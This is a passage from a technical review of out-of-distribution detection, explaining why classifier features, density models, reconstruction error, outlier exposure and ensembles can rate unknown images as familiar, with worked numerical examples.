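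However, unknown inputs do not always produce weak features. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) notes that some researchers found shorter feature vectors for unknown inputs than for known ones, while others found longer ones. The lengths also vary between known classes. A detector that treats weak features as a sign of novelty may therefore work on one network and fail on another.

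### How much information the features hold

A poor AUROC can mean that the features lack the necessary information or that the score fails to use it. Garrepalli distinguished these cases by training a classifier, which he calls an oracle, to tell known from unknown images using their features. A real detector has no unknown images to train on. If the oracle succeeds where an ordinary score fails, the information was in the features.

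Garrepalli used CIFAR-10 with six known classes and CIFAR-100 with 80, and treated the remaining classes as unknown. The oracles were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The comparison included two standard outlier detectors. An isolation forest scores a point by how few random splits separate it from the rest. The local outlier factor compares a point's distance from its nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own. The table gives the AUROC on features from ordinary classifier training and includes the better of two oracles for each data set.

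| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Isolation forest | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Maximum logit | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Oracle | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Oracle, with features also trained on the unknown classes | 0.99 | 0.82 |

The local outlier factor did worse than chance, rating unknown images as slightly more typical than known ones. This fits Dietterich and Guyer's plot, where the unknown images lay in the middle. How the features are trained also matters. When Garrepalli trained the network to place images of the same class close together and rescaled every vector to length 1, the local outlier factor's performance rose to 0.66 on CIFAR-10.

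The maximum logit's AUROC was 0.13 below the oracle's on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 below it on CIFAR-100, so the features held information that the maximum logit did not use. Training a network to reconstruct images as well as classify them raised the oracle's AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 0.98, while the maximum logit's stayed at 0.79. Garrepalli concluded that researchers should work mainly on better scores, although the oracle's modest result on CIFAR-100 suggested that features also need to improve as the number of classes grows.

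That conclusion relies on oracles that learned from examples of the same unknown classes on which Garrepalli tested them, so they could pick out whatever distinguished those classes. A detector that has to work on any unknown class cannot do this. The oracle's AUROC isn't a strict upper limit either. On the same features from the network trained on both tasks, one oracle reached 0.98 and another 0.85, so a better one might score even higher. The networks were also weak classifiers by current standards, with about 56% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

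### Indistinguishable and irrelevant features

Li and colleagues applied the same idea to four networks trained on ImageNet. Their oracle was a linear classifier, and the unknown images came from three collections: textures, plants and animals, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects outside the thousand ImageNet classes. Even when trained on examples of the unknown images, the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder collections from the known images. Li and colleagues attribute this shortfall to indistinguishable features and call it irreducible for any method that uses those features. That claim is too strong, because a linear classifier can separate features only with a flat boundary. The overlap bound is irreducible, but their oracle only estimates it.

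They attribute a second part of the error to irrelevant features. The features may contain the information needed to detect an unknown object, but only in a few directions among hundreds, and a distance score sums the differences across all of them. If a feature vector has 500 independent directions, each with a variance of 1 for known inputs, the squared distance from the mean averages 500, with a standard deviation of about 32. An unknown input that differs by four standard deviations in one direction adds only 16, or half a standard deviation of the total. If the detector used just ten directions including that one, the average would be 10 and the standard deviation about 4.5, so the same 16 would be more than three standard deviations.

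Li and colleagues measured the effect by using the unknown images to choose the directions before computing Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, this gain accounted for nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. But the best directions depended on the unknown images. On one of the transformers, the directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on the textures and on the plants and animals. A detector whose directions must be chosen without examples of the unknown inputs may therefore miss much of the unused information that Garrepalli found.

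In a small experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and used dogs as the unknown class. The features that separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks also fit dogs, and in a plot of the two main directions the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. These results are what one would expect if training had kept nothing that separates cats from dogs, but they don't prove it. The plot shows only two directions, and an oracle can succeed where a distance score fails.

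### Ambiguity mistaken for novelty

The same overlap affects scores based on the logits, because the logits are computed from the features. These scores can also wrongly flag an ambiguous input as unknown, such as the blurred insect that fits two known species. Li and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet.

Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several of the thousand classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, so more than one label is right. These images still count as known inputs. Li and colleagues identified them using human annotations and found that the networks' uncertainty about them was well above average. Logit-based scores separated these images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

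Classifiers also make the opposite error and accept unknown images as known. Photographs of striped textures belong to none of the ImageNet classes, but the networks labeled them with about as much certainty as known images, and every logit-based score that Li and colleagues tried did little better than chance. Across 14 networks, such scores accepted more than 60% of unknown images on average when set to accept 95% of known ones. Li and colleagues conclude that classifiers trained only on known classes are unsuited to detecting new ones, and that larger pretrained models, example outliers and ensembles do not remove the underlying mismatch.

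### Neural collapse

Long training can discard even more information through neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020 and which underlies MahaVar's bounds. As the features of each class move closer to the class mean, they concentrate in the C − 1 directions that the means of C classes span. With ten classes and 2,048 features, known images vary almost entirely along nine directions and very little along the other 2,039. Researchers disagree about whether neural collapse hurts detection of unknown objects.

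*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) studies networks trained on images of a single kind, such as tissue slides or satellite pictures, and calls the collapsed geometry of their features "catastrophic for OOD detection". All tissue slides share a certain look, but it doesn't help distinguish one tissue from another, so training need not preserve the features that record it. A photograph from a different source may then differ from the slides mainly in directions that training has flattened. In six of the paper's eight image collections, the features varied in about as many directions as there were classes. The paper also proves that distance and logit scores will be nearly the same for known and unknown inputs if the features of both have little length outside the class directions and are similar within them. It does not claim that every possible score must fail.

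In *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) agree that the class directions dominate ordinary distances, but they think the collapse can help detect unknown objects. If known images hardly vary in the flattened directions, even a small deviation there is suspicious. Their method, D-KNN, measures nearest-neighbour distance separately in the main and the flattened directions. It then divides each distance by its standard deviation among known images, which magnifies small deviations.

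They support it with a short argument. Let σ be the standard deviation of the distance for known images, and suppose that unknown images are on average at least Δ farther away. With the threshold halfway across that gap, Chebyshev's inequality limits the false-alarm rate to 4σ²/Δ². If Δ is 1 and σ is 0.1, the limit is 4%, and it goes to zero as collapse shrinks σ. However, the argument does not limit missed detections, which depend on how widely the unknown images vary. It also assumes that the gap exists, which is the point in dispute.

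On a CIFAR-100 network, ordinary nearest-neighbour distance accepted 31% of handwritten digits as known, while D-KNN accepted 2%. The energy score accepted almost none of the same digits, so the distance score caused the misses, not the features. On ImageNet, D-KNN reduced the average share of unknown images accepted only from 57% to 55%.

The overlap bound helps reconcile these positions. Shrinking a direction by the same factor for all inputs leaves the total variation distance unchanged, and a detector can undo the shrinkage by rescaling. Collapse permanently harms detection only where it makes unknown inputs as small as known ones in the flattened directions. Yang and colleagues' own measurements suggest that collapse often doesn't go that far. In 28 of 30 tests on the six collapsed collections, unknown images had more length in those directions on average than known images did, although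 the two groups could still overlap heavily.

### Better classifiers

Vaze, Han, Vedaldi and Zisserman gave a more hopeful reply in *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need* (2022). They trained an ordinary classifier with great care and used its maximum logit to detect new classes. Dietterich lists the main ingredients:

- a learning rate that rises at the start of training and then gradually declines
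- random distortions of the training images
- label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class slightly below 1

Dietterich and Guyer report that a classifier trained this way matched methods designed for open-set recognition. Garrepalli found that more accurate classifiers generally had more informative features. Under the familiarity hypothesis, a possible reason is that a better classifier has more dependable features for the known classes, so their absence is a clearer sign that an object is new.

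But high accuracy doesn't guarantee good detection. One of Vaze and colleagues' networks classified six CIFAR-10 classes with 94.6% accuracy and detected the other four with an AUROC of 0.877. The network that Li and colleagues trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was just as accurate, but Mahalanobis distance on its features barely detected dogs. The two tests used different scores, so they are not strictly comparable, but the choice of unknown class clearly matters as well. In *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, Lang (2024) notes that Vaze and colleagues found detection harder when the new classes were closer in meaning to the known ones. Lang calls this the "familiarity trap", because a classifier tends to confidently mistake a very similar new class for a familiar one.

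### Recovering what the logits ignore

Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that some of the missing information is still in the features and disappears only when the network computes the logits. For each class, many features that matter for other classes have weights close to zero. A network that has learned to recognise both elephants and birds may have a feature that responds to wings, but that feature will hardly affect the elephant logit. They call this attenuation, and their detector, COSTARR, is meant to use the attenuated features.

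For the predicted class m, COSTARR joins two vectors end to end. One is the feature vector z, and the other is the same vector with each feature multiplied by its weight for class m. It then computes the cosine of the angle between the joined vector and the average joined vector of the class's correctly classified training images. With the sign reversed so that higher means less familiar, the score is

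A(x) = −λ(x) · ½(1 + cos θ)

where θ is that angle and λ(x) is the largest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose a classifier has three features, for a trunk, large ears and wings, with weights of 1, 1 and 0 for the elephant class. An average elephant has feature values of 2, 2 and 0, and a winged one has 2, 2 and 3. Both have an elephant logit of 4, so the maximum logit cannot separate them. The joined vectors are (2, 2, 0, 2, 2, 0) and (2, 2, 3, 2, 2, 0), and their cosine similarity is 16/(4 × 5) = 0.8. If λ is 0.8 for both, the average elephant scores −0.80 and the winged one −0.72. The higher score means that the winged elephant counts as less familiar.

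Rabinowitz and colleagues tested COSTARR on five networks trained on ImageNet. They set each detector's threshold using one collection of unknown images and measured overall accuracy, counting an unknown image as correct if the detector rejected it. On NINCO, a collection chosen to avoid overlap with ImageNet's classes, COSTARR reached 0.69 with a ResNet-50 network, compared with 0.64 for the maximum logit and 0.68 for softmax confidence. With Hiera-H, a more recent network, it reached 0.79, compared with 0.72 and 0.74 for the other two. It also beat PostMax, the strongest earlier method on most of these networks, though on one network the scores were 0.756 and 0.755.

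The gains are consistent, but they support the attenuation explanation more strongly for some models than for others. In a separate test on NINCO, removing the unweighted features and the logit factor from the comparison lowered ResNet-50's result from 0.70 to 0.37 on a measure that combines classification and rejection, but lowered Hiera-H's by only 0.005. For Hiera-H, then, the weighted features alone contained nearly all the useful information.

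COSTARR can recover information in the features that the last layer ignores, but it cannot recover information that the feature extractor never recorded. Its score is a function of z, so the overlap bound still applies. It can flag the winged elephant only if some feature responds to wings, and it could not separate cats from dogs on a network that gives them the same features.

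## Why can a density model rate unknown inputs as normal?

A classifier's features can omit whatever separates a dog from a cat. A density model, by contrast, learns from images without labels, and its training rewards it for accounting for every pixel. It gives each possible image a probability density p(x), from which the novelty score follows directly:

A(x) = −log p(x)

Christopher Bishop proposed using density models to detect unknown inputs in 1994. Where the density is low, a classifier has probably seen few training examples, so a system has reason to distrust the classifier's label.

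### Four kinds of density model

An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, treats an image as a sequence of pixel values. It estimates the probability of each value given the values before it, then multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of the whole image.

A normalizing flow, such as Glow, learns an invertible function f that turns an image x into a latent vector z = f(x) with equally many entries. Training makes the latent vectors of the training images resemble samples from a standard normal distribution, whose density is p_Z. The density of an image is then

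log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f at x. The last term, the volume term, records how much f stretches the space around x.

A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a shorter latent vector and rebuilds the image from it. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, one step at a time. Both give a lower bound on log p(x), not its exact value.

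Researchers usually report the result in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure means a higher density.

### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They also trained it on FashionMNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothes, and tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

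| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |

In both cases the unknown images had the higher density. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits. A typical house number therefore has a density about 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Glow scored 2.057 bits per dimension on house numbers when trained on them, not much better than the 2.389 it scored when trained without them.

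Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The whole distribution of densities was shifted, so a few extreme images did not cause the gap. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder showed the same gap. It was present throughout training, and averaging five separately trained models left it almost unchanged. However, a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images lower densities than house numbers.

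Diffusion models have the same problem. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) trained Glow and a diffusion model separately on each of four image collections. The training collection had surprisingly little effect on how the models ranked the four by density.

### High density and low probability

A much simpler model shows how this can happen. Suppose that the density model is a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions and that it is exactly right about the known inputs. The log density of a point is

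log p(x) = −(3,072/2) log 2π − ‖x‖²/2

Only the squared length ‖x‖² differs between points. It averages 3,072 for known inputs, so the last term averages −1,536. Suppose unknown inputs have the same mean but a variance of 0.25 in each dimension. Their squared length averages 768, so the last term averages −384. Unknown inputs therefore score 1,152 nats higher on average, where one nat multiplies the density by e, or about 2.72. The log density of known inputs has a standard deviation of only 39 nats, so the model rates practically every unknown input as more familiar than every known one.

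Yet this distribution would almost never produce such an input, because density is probability per unit of volume. Halving the radius of a thin shell around the mean shrinks its volume by a factor of e^2129. The density rises by a factor of only e^1152, so the probability of an input falling in the shell still drops.

Real images follow a similar pattern. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the pixel values of house numbers have roughly the same averages as those of CIFAR-10 but smaller variances, so the house numbers "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution. For a flow whose volume term is the same for every image, they derived an approximate formula for the average log density of house numbers minus that of CIFAR-10 images:

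difference ≈ (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ²

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the differences in variance for the three colour channels. The α values depend on the flow's weights, and σ² is the variance of the latent distribution. Squares cannot be negative, so the formula gives house numbers the higher density whatever weights the flow learns. The formula is a crude approximation that assumes equal means, and it does not cover the ordinary version of Glow. But it correctly predicts that fading an image towards grey, which shrinks its variance, raises its density. Images of a single colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

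Dauncey and colleagues give a geometric explanation. If the space of all possible 28-by-28 greyscale images has a volume of 1, all the MNIST digits fit into a region of fairly smooth images with a volume of 10⁻¹¹⁶. A model that gives this region a probability of only 10⁻⁵⁰ still gives it an average density of 10⁶⁶, compared with 1 for the whole space. Digits would therefore have a high density even though the model would never generate one in practice. Nalisnick and colleagues measured far higher densities than this, so the digits presumably occupy a much smaller region.

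### Typicality tests

In high dimensions, nearly all samples from a distribution have a log density close to the average. The points for which this holds make up the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed flagging inputs whose density is either too low or too high:

A(x) = |−log p(x) − H|

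Here H is the average of −log p(x) over the training images. In the normal-distribution example, −log p(x) differs from H by about 1,152 nats for unknown inputs and by at most 80 for most known ones, so the test catches all the unknown inputs.

The values of −log p(x) for single images overlap more than this, so the test averages them over a batch of images from the same source and compares the average with H. The table gives the share of unknown batches the test flagged, using a threshold that flagged about 1% of known batches.

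| Glow trained on | Unknown images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | House numbers | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Larger batches help a great deal, but a car cannot wait for 25 pictures of unknown objects before reacting to the first. The test also sometimes fails on large batches. With CIFAR-10 as the known collection and CIFAR-100 as the unknown one, it flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images. When Glow was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the average for CIFAR images was closer to H than the average for new portraits, so no threshold could reject the CIFAR images without also rejecting the portraits.

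The result also depends on the density model. With FashionMNIST as the known dataset and pictures of letters as the unknown one, the test flagged 99% of two-image batches using a variational autoencoder, but 1% of 25-image batches using PixelCNN.

A typicality test can accept unknown inputs partly because it reduces the whole input to one number. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022) consider a test on the length of a flow's latent vector, which is typically about √5 in five dimensions. The test accepts the vector (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0), although all of its length comes from one entry. The equivalent vector in 3,072 dimensions has one entry of about 55 and zeros everywhere else, which a standard normal distribution would practically never produce.

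Li and colleagues object that the choice of which number to test is arbitrary. A latent vector of 3,072 zeros is highly atypical in length, while a vector of 3,072 ones is perfectly typical. Testing the average of the entries, which should be within a few hundredths of zero, gives the opposite result.

### Likelihood ratios and image complexity

Another group of repairs tries to cancel the advantage of simple images. According to Dauncey and colleagues, Serrà and colleagues found that the density a model gives an image correlates strongly with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink it. A likelihood ratio compares the density model with a second model of the "background", meaning properties that have little to do with the objects in the image:

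A(x) = log p_background(x) − log p(x)

Ren and colleagues trained the background model on copies of the training images in which they had replaced randomly chosen pixels with random values. Both models give a smooth image a high density, so its advantage largely cancels out.

Serrà and colleagues used an image compressor instead. A compressor that uses L(x) bits for an image acts like a background model that gives the image a probability of 2 to the power −L(x), so the score becomes −log₂ p(x) − L(x). Suppose the density model uses 3.4 bits per dimension for a photograph of a horse and the compressor uses 4.5, while for a house number the density model uses 2.4 and the compressor 2.9. The scores per dimension are −1.1 for the horse and −0.5 for the house number, so the house number now counts as less familiar.

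If the background model matched the true distribution of unknown inputs, no score would separate them from known inputs better than the likelihood ratio. But in an open world, the background model is only a guess. Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example in which known and unknown inputs follow normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 0 and 2, respectively. The log ratio of the unknown density to the known density is 2x − 2, so a higher score marks an input as more likely to be unknown. The score correctly rises from −2 at x = 0 to 4 at x = 3, but an unexpected input at x = −5 scores −12, which makes it look more familiar than practically any known input. A likelihood ratio can therefore fail badly on unknowns that differ from known inputs in a way the background model does not represent.

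### Densities change with the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect density model would not be enough to determine which inputs are anomalous.

A grid of pixel values is only one way to record a scene. An invertible function f can convert it into other coordinates, z = f(x), without losing any information. Le Lan and Dinh therefore propose a principle: given unlimited data and a perfect model, a detector's verdict on an object should not depend on the coordinates. Densities break this principle. Where f spreads points apart, the density falls, and where it pushes them together, the density rises. In one dimension,

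p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

Suppose known inputs lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x. Changing the coordinate to z = x⁴ gives a density of 2x/(4x³) = 1/(2x²), and changing it to z = x² gives 2x/(2x) = 1.

| Input | Density in x | Density in z = x² | Density in z = x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| x = 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

The input 0.1 is more suspicious than 0.9 in the original coordinate, but less suspicious after the change to x⁴. All three densities are exactly right, and they describe the same inputs.

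Changing the coordinate to x² gives every input the same density. Le Lan and Dinh show that a transformation with this effect exists in any number of dimensions if the density is positive throughout a convex region. In the new coordinates, a density threshold cannot separate any two inputs, and every input passes a typicality test. They also show how to construct coordinates that produce any chosen ranking of inputs by density.

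Ordinary choices of coordinates can also change a density model's scores, even when they aren't made to defeat a detector. When Dauncey and colleagues converted 20 CIFAR-10 photographs from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness, the photographs' scores shifted by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension. That range is wider than the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between house numbers and CIFAR-10 under Glow, so the conversion alone could change which images a detector flags.

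As Li and colleagues point out, a detector needs the ratio p(x | unknown)/p(x), which is the same in any coordinates because the factor |f′(x)| cancels. Ranking inputs by −log p(x) alone treats the numerator as constant, which assumes that unknown inputs are spread evenly over the chosen coordinates. Pixel values are what the camera records, but using them as the coordinates means assuming that unknown inputs look like random static, whereas a deer on a road or a worm in a sample of stream insects looks nothing like it.

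The missing prior knowledge is therefore an assumption about what unknown inputs may look like, or about which differences from the training data matter. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that no test of a single input works against every distribution of unknowns, so some such assumption is unavoidable. To illustrate why one must choose which differences matter, Li and colleagues describe a collection of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If the collection contains as many dogs as cats, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that captures these frequencies will rate every dog as far more novel than any cat, which is useless to someone who wants to detect other animals.

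For sensor faults, designers have some of this knowledge. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, reason that a faulty or degraded camera mostly changes an image's fine detail. They blur each image to extract its coarse content and train a flow to model the remaining detail given that content. They report accurate detection of artificially degraded CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs. Flows are sensitive to pixel-level statistics, which makes them poor at noticing new objects but helps here. This detector is designed for covariate shift, not new classes.

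Dauncey and colleagues remove the dependence on coordinates differently. They use the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the model's parameters, which measures how strongly log p(x) would respond to a small change in them. Changing coordinates adds a term to log p(x) that does not involve the parameters, so the gradient stays the same. After training, the parameters should need little further adjustment to fit a known image but more to fit an unfamiliar one. The detector computes the size of the gradient in each layer of the network and compares these sizes with those for known images. It beat the typicality test for most of the pairs of collections and models they tried, including diffusion models. Invariance alone does not explain this success, because it does not guarantee that an unknown object will produce unusual gradients.

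### Better models that detect worse

Training a density model improves its fit to the known data but does not necessarily make it a better detector. In the one-dimensional example, where the known inputs have a mean of 0 and the unknown inputs a mean of 2, a perfect model of the known inputs flags values far from 0 on either side and reaches an AUROC of 0.86. A model with its mean moved to −10 fits the known inputs very badly, but it flags only high values, and the AUROC rises to 0.92, the best possible for these two distributions. The improvement depends entirely on where the unknown inputs lie. If their mean were −2, the same change would make detection far worse than chance.

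Li and colleagues found the same conflict in two experiments. In the first, they fitted the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score to the features of an ImageNet classifier. They then gradually replaced the model's covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary. As they did this, the model's fit to known images steadily worsened, while its detection of the ImageNet-OOD images steadily improved.

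The second experiment used flows of different sizes, trained on CelebA portraits, with CIFAR-10 images as unknowns. The flows with the poorest fit were also poor detectors, but beyond a certain point a better fit lowered the AUROC. Designers therefore cannot choose the best detector by its fit to known data alone.

Modern image generators have not solved the problem either. Li and colleagues tested the Diffusion Transformer, a large diffusion model trained on ImageNet, using its training loss as the novelty score. The score worked reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals outside the training classes but failed badly on photographs of textures. With softmax and energy scores from ordinary classifiers, these textures had been easier to detect than ImageNet-OOD.

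### Reconstruction error

Some detectors avoid densities and measure how well a model can rebuild its input. If g(x) is the model's reconstruction of x, the novelty score is the reconstruction error:

A(x) = ‖x − g(x)‖

The usual autoencoder compresses its input into a short vector and then reconstructs the input from that vector. Because it is trained only on known inputs, it should reconstruct unknown ones less accurately.

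An autoencoder can rate unknown inputs as normal because nothing in its training requires it to rebuild them badly. Suppose that known inputs have two values, the first between −3 and 3 and the second always close to 0. An autoencoder may then keep the first value and output 0 for the second. It rebuilds the known input (2, 0.1) with an error of 0.1, but it rebuilds (50, 0), which is far outside the training data, with an error of 0. Designers can shorten the compressed vector so that fewer unknown inputs are rated as normal, but if it is too short, the model also rebuilds known inputs badly.

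Osada and colleagues apply the idea to flows. In theory a flow can recover its input exactly, but in practice rounding leaves small errors. They expect these errors to be larger for unknown inputs because they assume that known images lie on a thin, curved surface within the space of all images. Near that surface the density changes abruptly, which can make the inverse function magnify small errors. The inequality they rely on sets only an upper limit on the reconstruction error, so it allows large errors for unknown inputs but doesn't guarantee them.

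Their full method also moves each latent vector towards the typical length before reconstructing the image. The further the vector is from that length, the more it moves, which adds to the error of atypical inputs. They report an average AUROC above 0.95 on ImageNet. But if an unknown input's latent vector already has the typical length, this step doesn't increase its error, and the detector must rely on rounding errors alone.

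Using a diffusion model avoids the need to choose the length of the compressed vector. Viviers and colleagues describe a method by Graham and colleagues that adds different amounts of noise to an image, has a diffusion model restore it each time, and compares the restored images with the original. More noise removes more of the original, so the model must fill in more from what it learned in training.

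But a powerful model may restore unknown images too. Li and colleagues added three levels of noise to texture photographs, the strongest more than halfway to pure noise on the model's scale. The Diffusion Transformer often restored the photographs accurately, although it had never trained on that collection. ImageNet photographs contain plenty of fur, fabric and bark, and a model that has learned to restore those surfaces can probably restore a close-up of a texture as well.

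## Do example outliers, ensembles or larger pretrained models close the gap?

A classifier may never learn the features that would reveal an unknown object, and a density model of raw pixels learns many details but not which ones matter. A better detection score can only partly fix either problem, so researchers have also tried to change what the network learns. They have trained networks on examples of unknown inputs, combined the predictions of several networks, and used features from much larger networks trained on far more varied images.

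### Training on example outliers

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds a second collection of images to a classifier's training. These outliers belong to none of the known classes, and the training teaches the network to be unsure about them. Li and colleagues write the loss as

L = E_known[CE(f(x), y)] + α E_outlier[CE(f(x′), u)]

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and y is the correct class of a known image x. The target u for an outlier x′ gives every class the same probability, and α sets how much the outliers count. With three classes, an outlier has a cross-entropy of 2.03 if the network assigns probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and 1.10, the lowest possible value, if it assigns equal probabilities. This training is meant to make the network unsure about unknown inputs that were not in the outlier collection as well.

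Li and colleagues trained two small networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outliers from a dataset of natural images. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the six datasets of unknown inputs they tried, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers.

The network also became less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and its accuracy fell by over 10% under covariate shift. The shifted images included photographs of the same classes from other collections and CIFAR-10 images with simulated fog, snow or blur. A network that has learned to give low confidence to a wide range of unfamiliar images may also give low confidence to a familiar object in fog. A car using such a network could detect more strange objects but recognise fewer pedestrians in bad weather. The loss was measured on one small network with one outlier collection, so its size may differ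 elsewhere.

### An extra class for everything else

Designers can also add an "anything else" class to the classifier and train it on example outliers. The probability of that class becomes the novelty score. Without this class, softmax splits all the probability among the known classes, even when the input belongs to none of them.

If training uses equal numbers of known images and outliers, an ideal classifier would output

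P(anything else | x) = p_outlier(x) / (p_outlier(x) + p_known(x))

Ranking inputs by this probability is the same as ranking them by the ratio of the two densities. The extra class's probability therefore acts as a likelihood ratio with the outlier collection as its background model, and it has the same weakness. For an input unlike both collections, the score depends on how the network extrapolates.

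Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", and tested it on the other CIFAR-100 classes. It detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A collection with more than two outlier classes would cover more cases. But Li and colleagues conclude that the outliers must represent what the system will meet, which they consider unrealistic for driving, where each unknown is different. In the stream project, the designers could have added a class for leaves and twigs, since they knew that nets bring them up, but nobody could have supplied pictures of undescribed species.

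### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

Training data usually leave many settings of a network's weights plausible. An ensemble samples this range by training several networks from different starting points, and a Bayesian method fits a probability distribution over the weights. Either way, each input gets several predictions, and their total uncertainty splits into two parts:

H(average prediction) = average of H(prediction) + disagreement

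H is entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability. The average entropy is the aleatoric part, and the disagreement, formally the mutual information between the label and the weights, is the epistemic part.

If two networks classify a blurred photograph as one of two insect species, and both give each species a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If the insect is unfamiliar and each network gives 0.99 to a different species, the average is again an even split with an entropy of 1 bit. But each network's prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the remaining 0.92 bits come from disagreement between the networks.

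However, the networks disagree only about which known label to assign. If all of them confidently call a dog a truck, the epistemic uncertainty is close to zero. Li and colleagues also note that this uncertainty shrinks as the known data grow, because more data narrow the range of plausible weights until the predictions agree on unknown inputs as well. They showed this with a Bayesian last layer that classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, its detection of unknown inputs got worse and approached that of an ordinary layer.

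Epistemic uncertainty lasts longest in feature directions that the known images hardly use, so it helps detect an unknown input only if that input stands out in one of those directions. Suppose the weight on one feature starts with a variance of 1, and each training image has a value of 1 or −1 for that feature. In a simple linear model with unit noise, n images reduce the variance to 1/(1 + n). An unknown input with a value of 3 then has a score variance of 9/(1 + n), which is 0.09 after 99 images and 0.0009 after 9,999. If the training images had values of only ±0.01, the weight's variance would still be about 0.5 after 9,999 images.

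*Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (Marković, Heins and colleagues, 2026) keeps the variance from vanishing by assuming that the best weights drift slightly during training. Before each batch of images, the method adds a small amount q to the variance. The variance then settles near √(q/λ), where λ is the precision that one batch contributes. With q = 0.0001 and λ = 100, it settles near 0.001 however long training lasts. Without drift, it would fall to about 0.00001 after a thousand batches. The layer divides an input's class scores by a number that grows with the remaining variance, which lowers its confidence on inputs in poorly explored directions.

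The layer was tested on features from DINOv3-Huge, a large pretrained image network whose weights were left unchanged. The table gives the share of unknown images accepted when the softmax confidence threshold was set to accept 95% of known images.

| Known | Unknown | Ordinary last layer | Earlier Bayesian layer | Layer with drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 3.2% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
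| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 3.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 27.6% | 25.6% | 17.9% |

The new layer did best in every row, but its uncertainty estimates may not be the reason, because the three layers also learned different average weights, which affect confidence too. The ordinary layer accepted 3.2% of house numbers, while softmax confidence on Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network accepted 68%. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that the features matter far more than the choice of last layer.

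### Features from foundation models

DINOv3 and its predecessor DINOv2 are foundation models, trained on very large image collections without labels. Features that describe fur or legs are useful in this training, but not in training a classifier only on cars and trucks. The network retains these features when engineers later use it to classify vehicles. Dietterich argues for this approach with the example of a Onewheel, a motorised board with a single wheel in the middle. The object would still be new to a car's classifier, but a broadly trained network should have the features to represent it and so separate it from the known objects.

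*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares several foundation models without further training. With a nearest-neighbour score, DINOv2 was much better than the others at separating ImageNet photographs from pictures of species, scenes and textures. It still failed in some cases where its features did not separate the images well.

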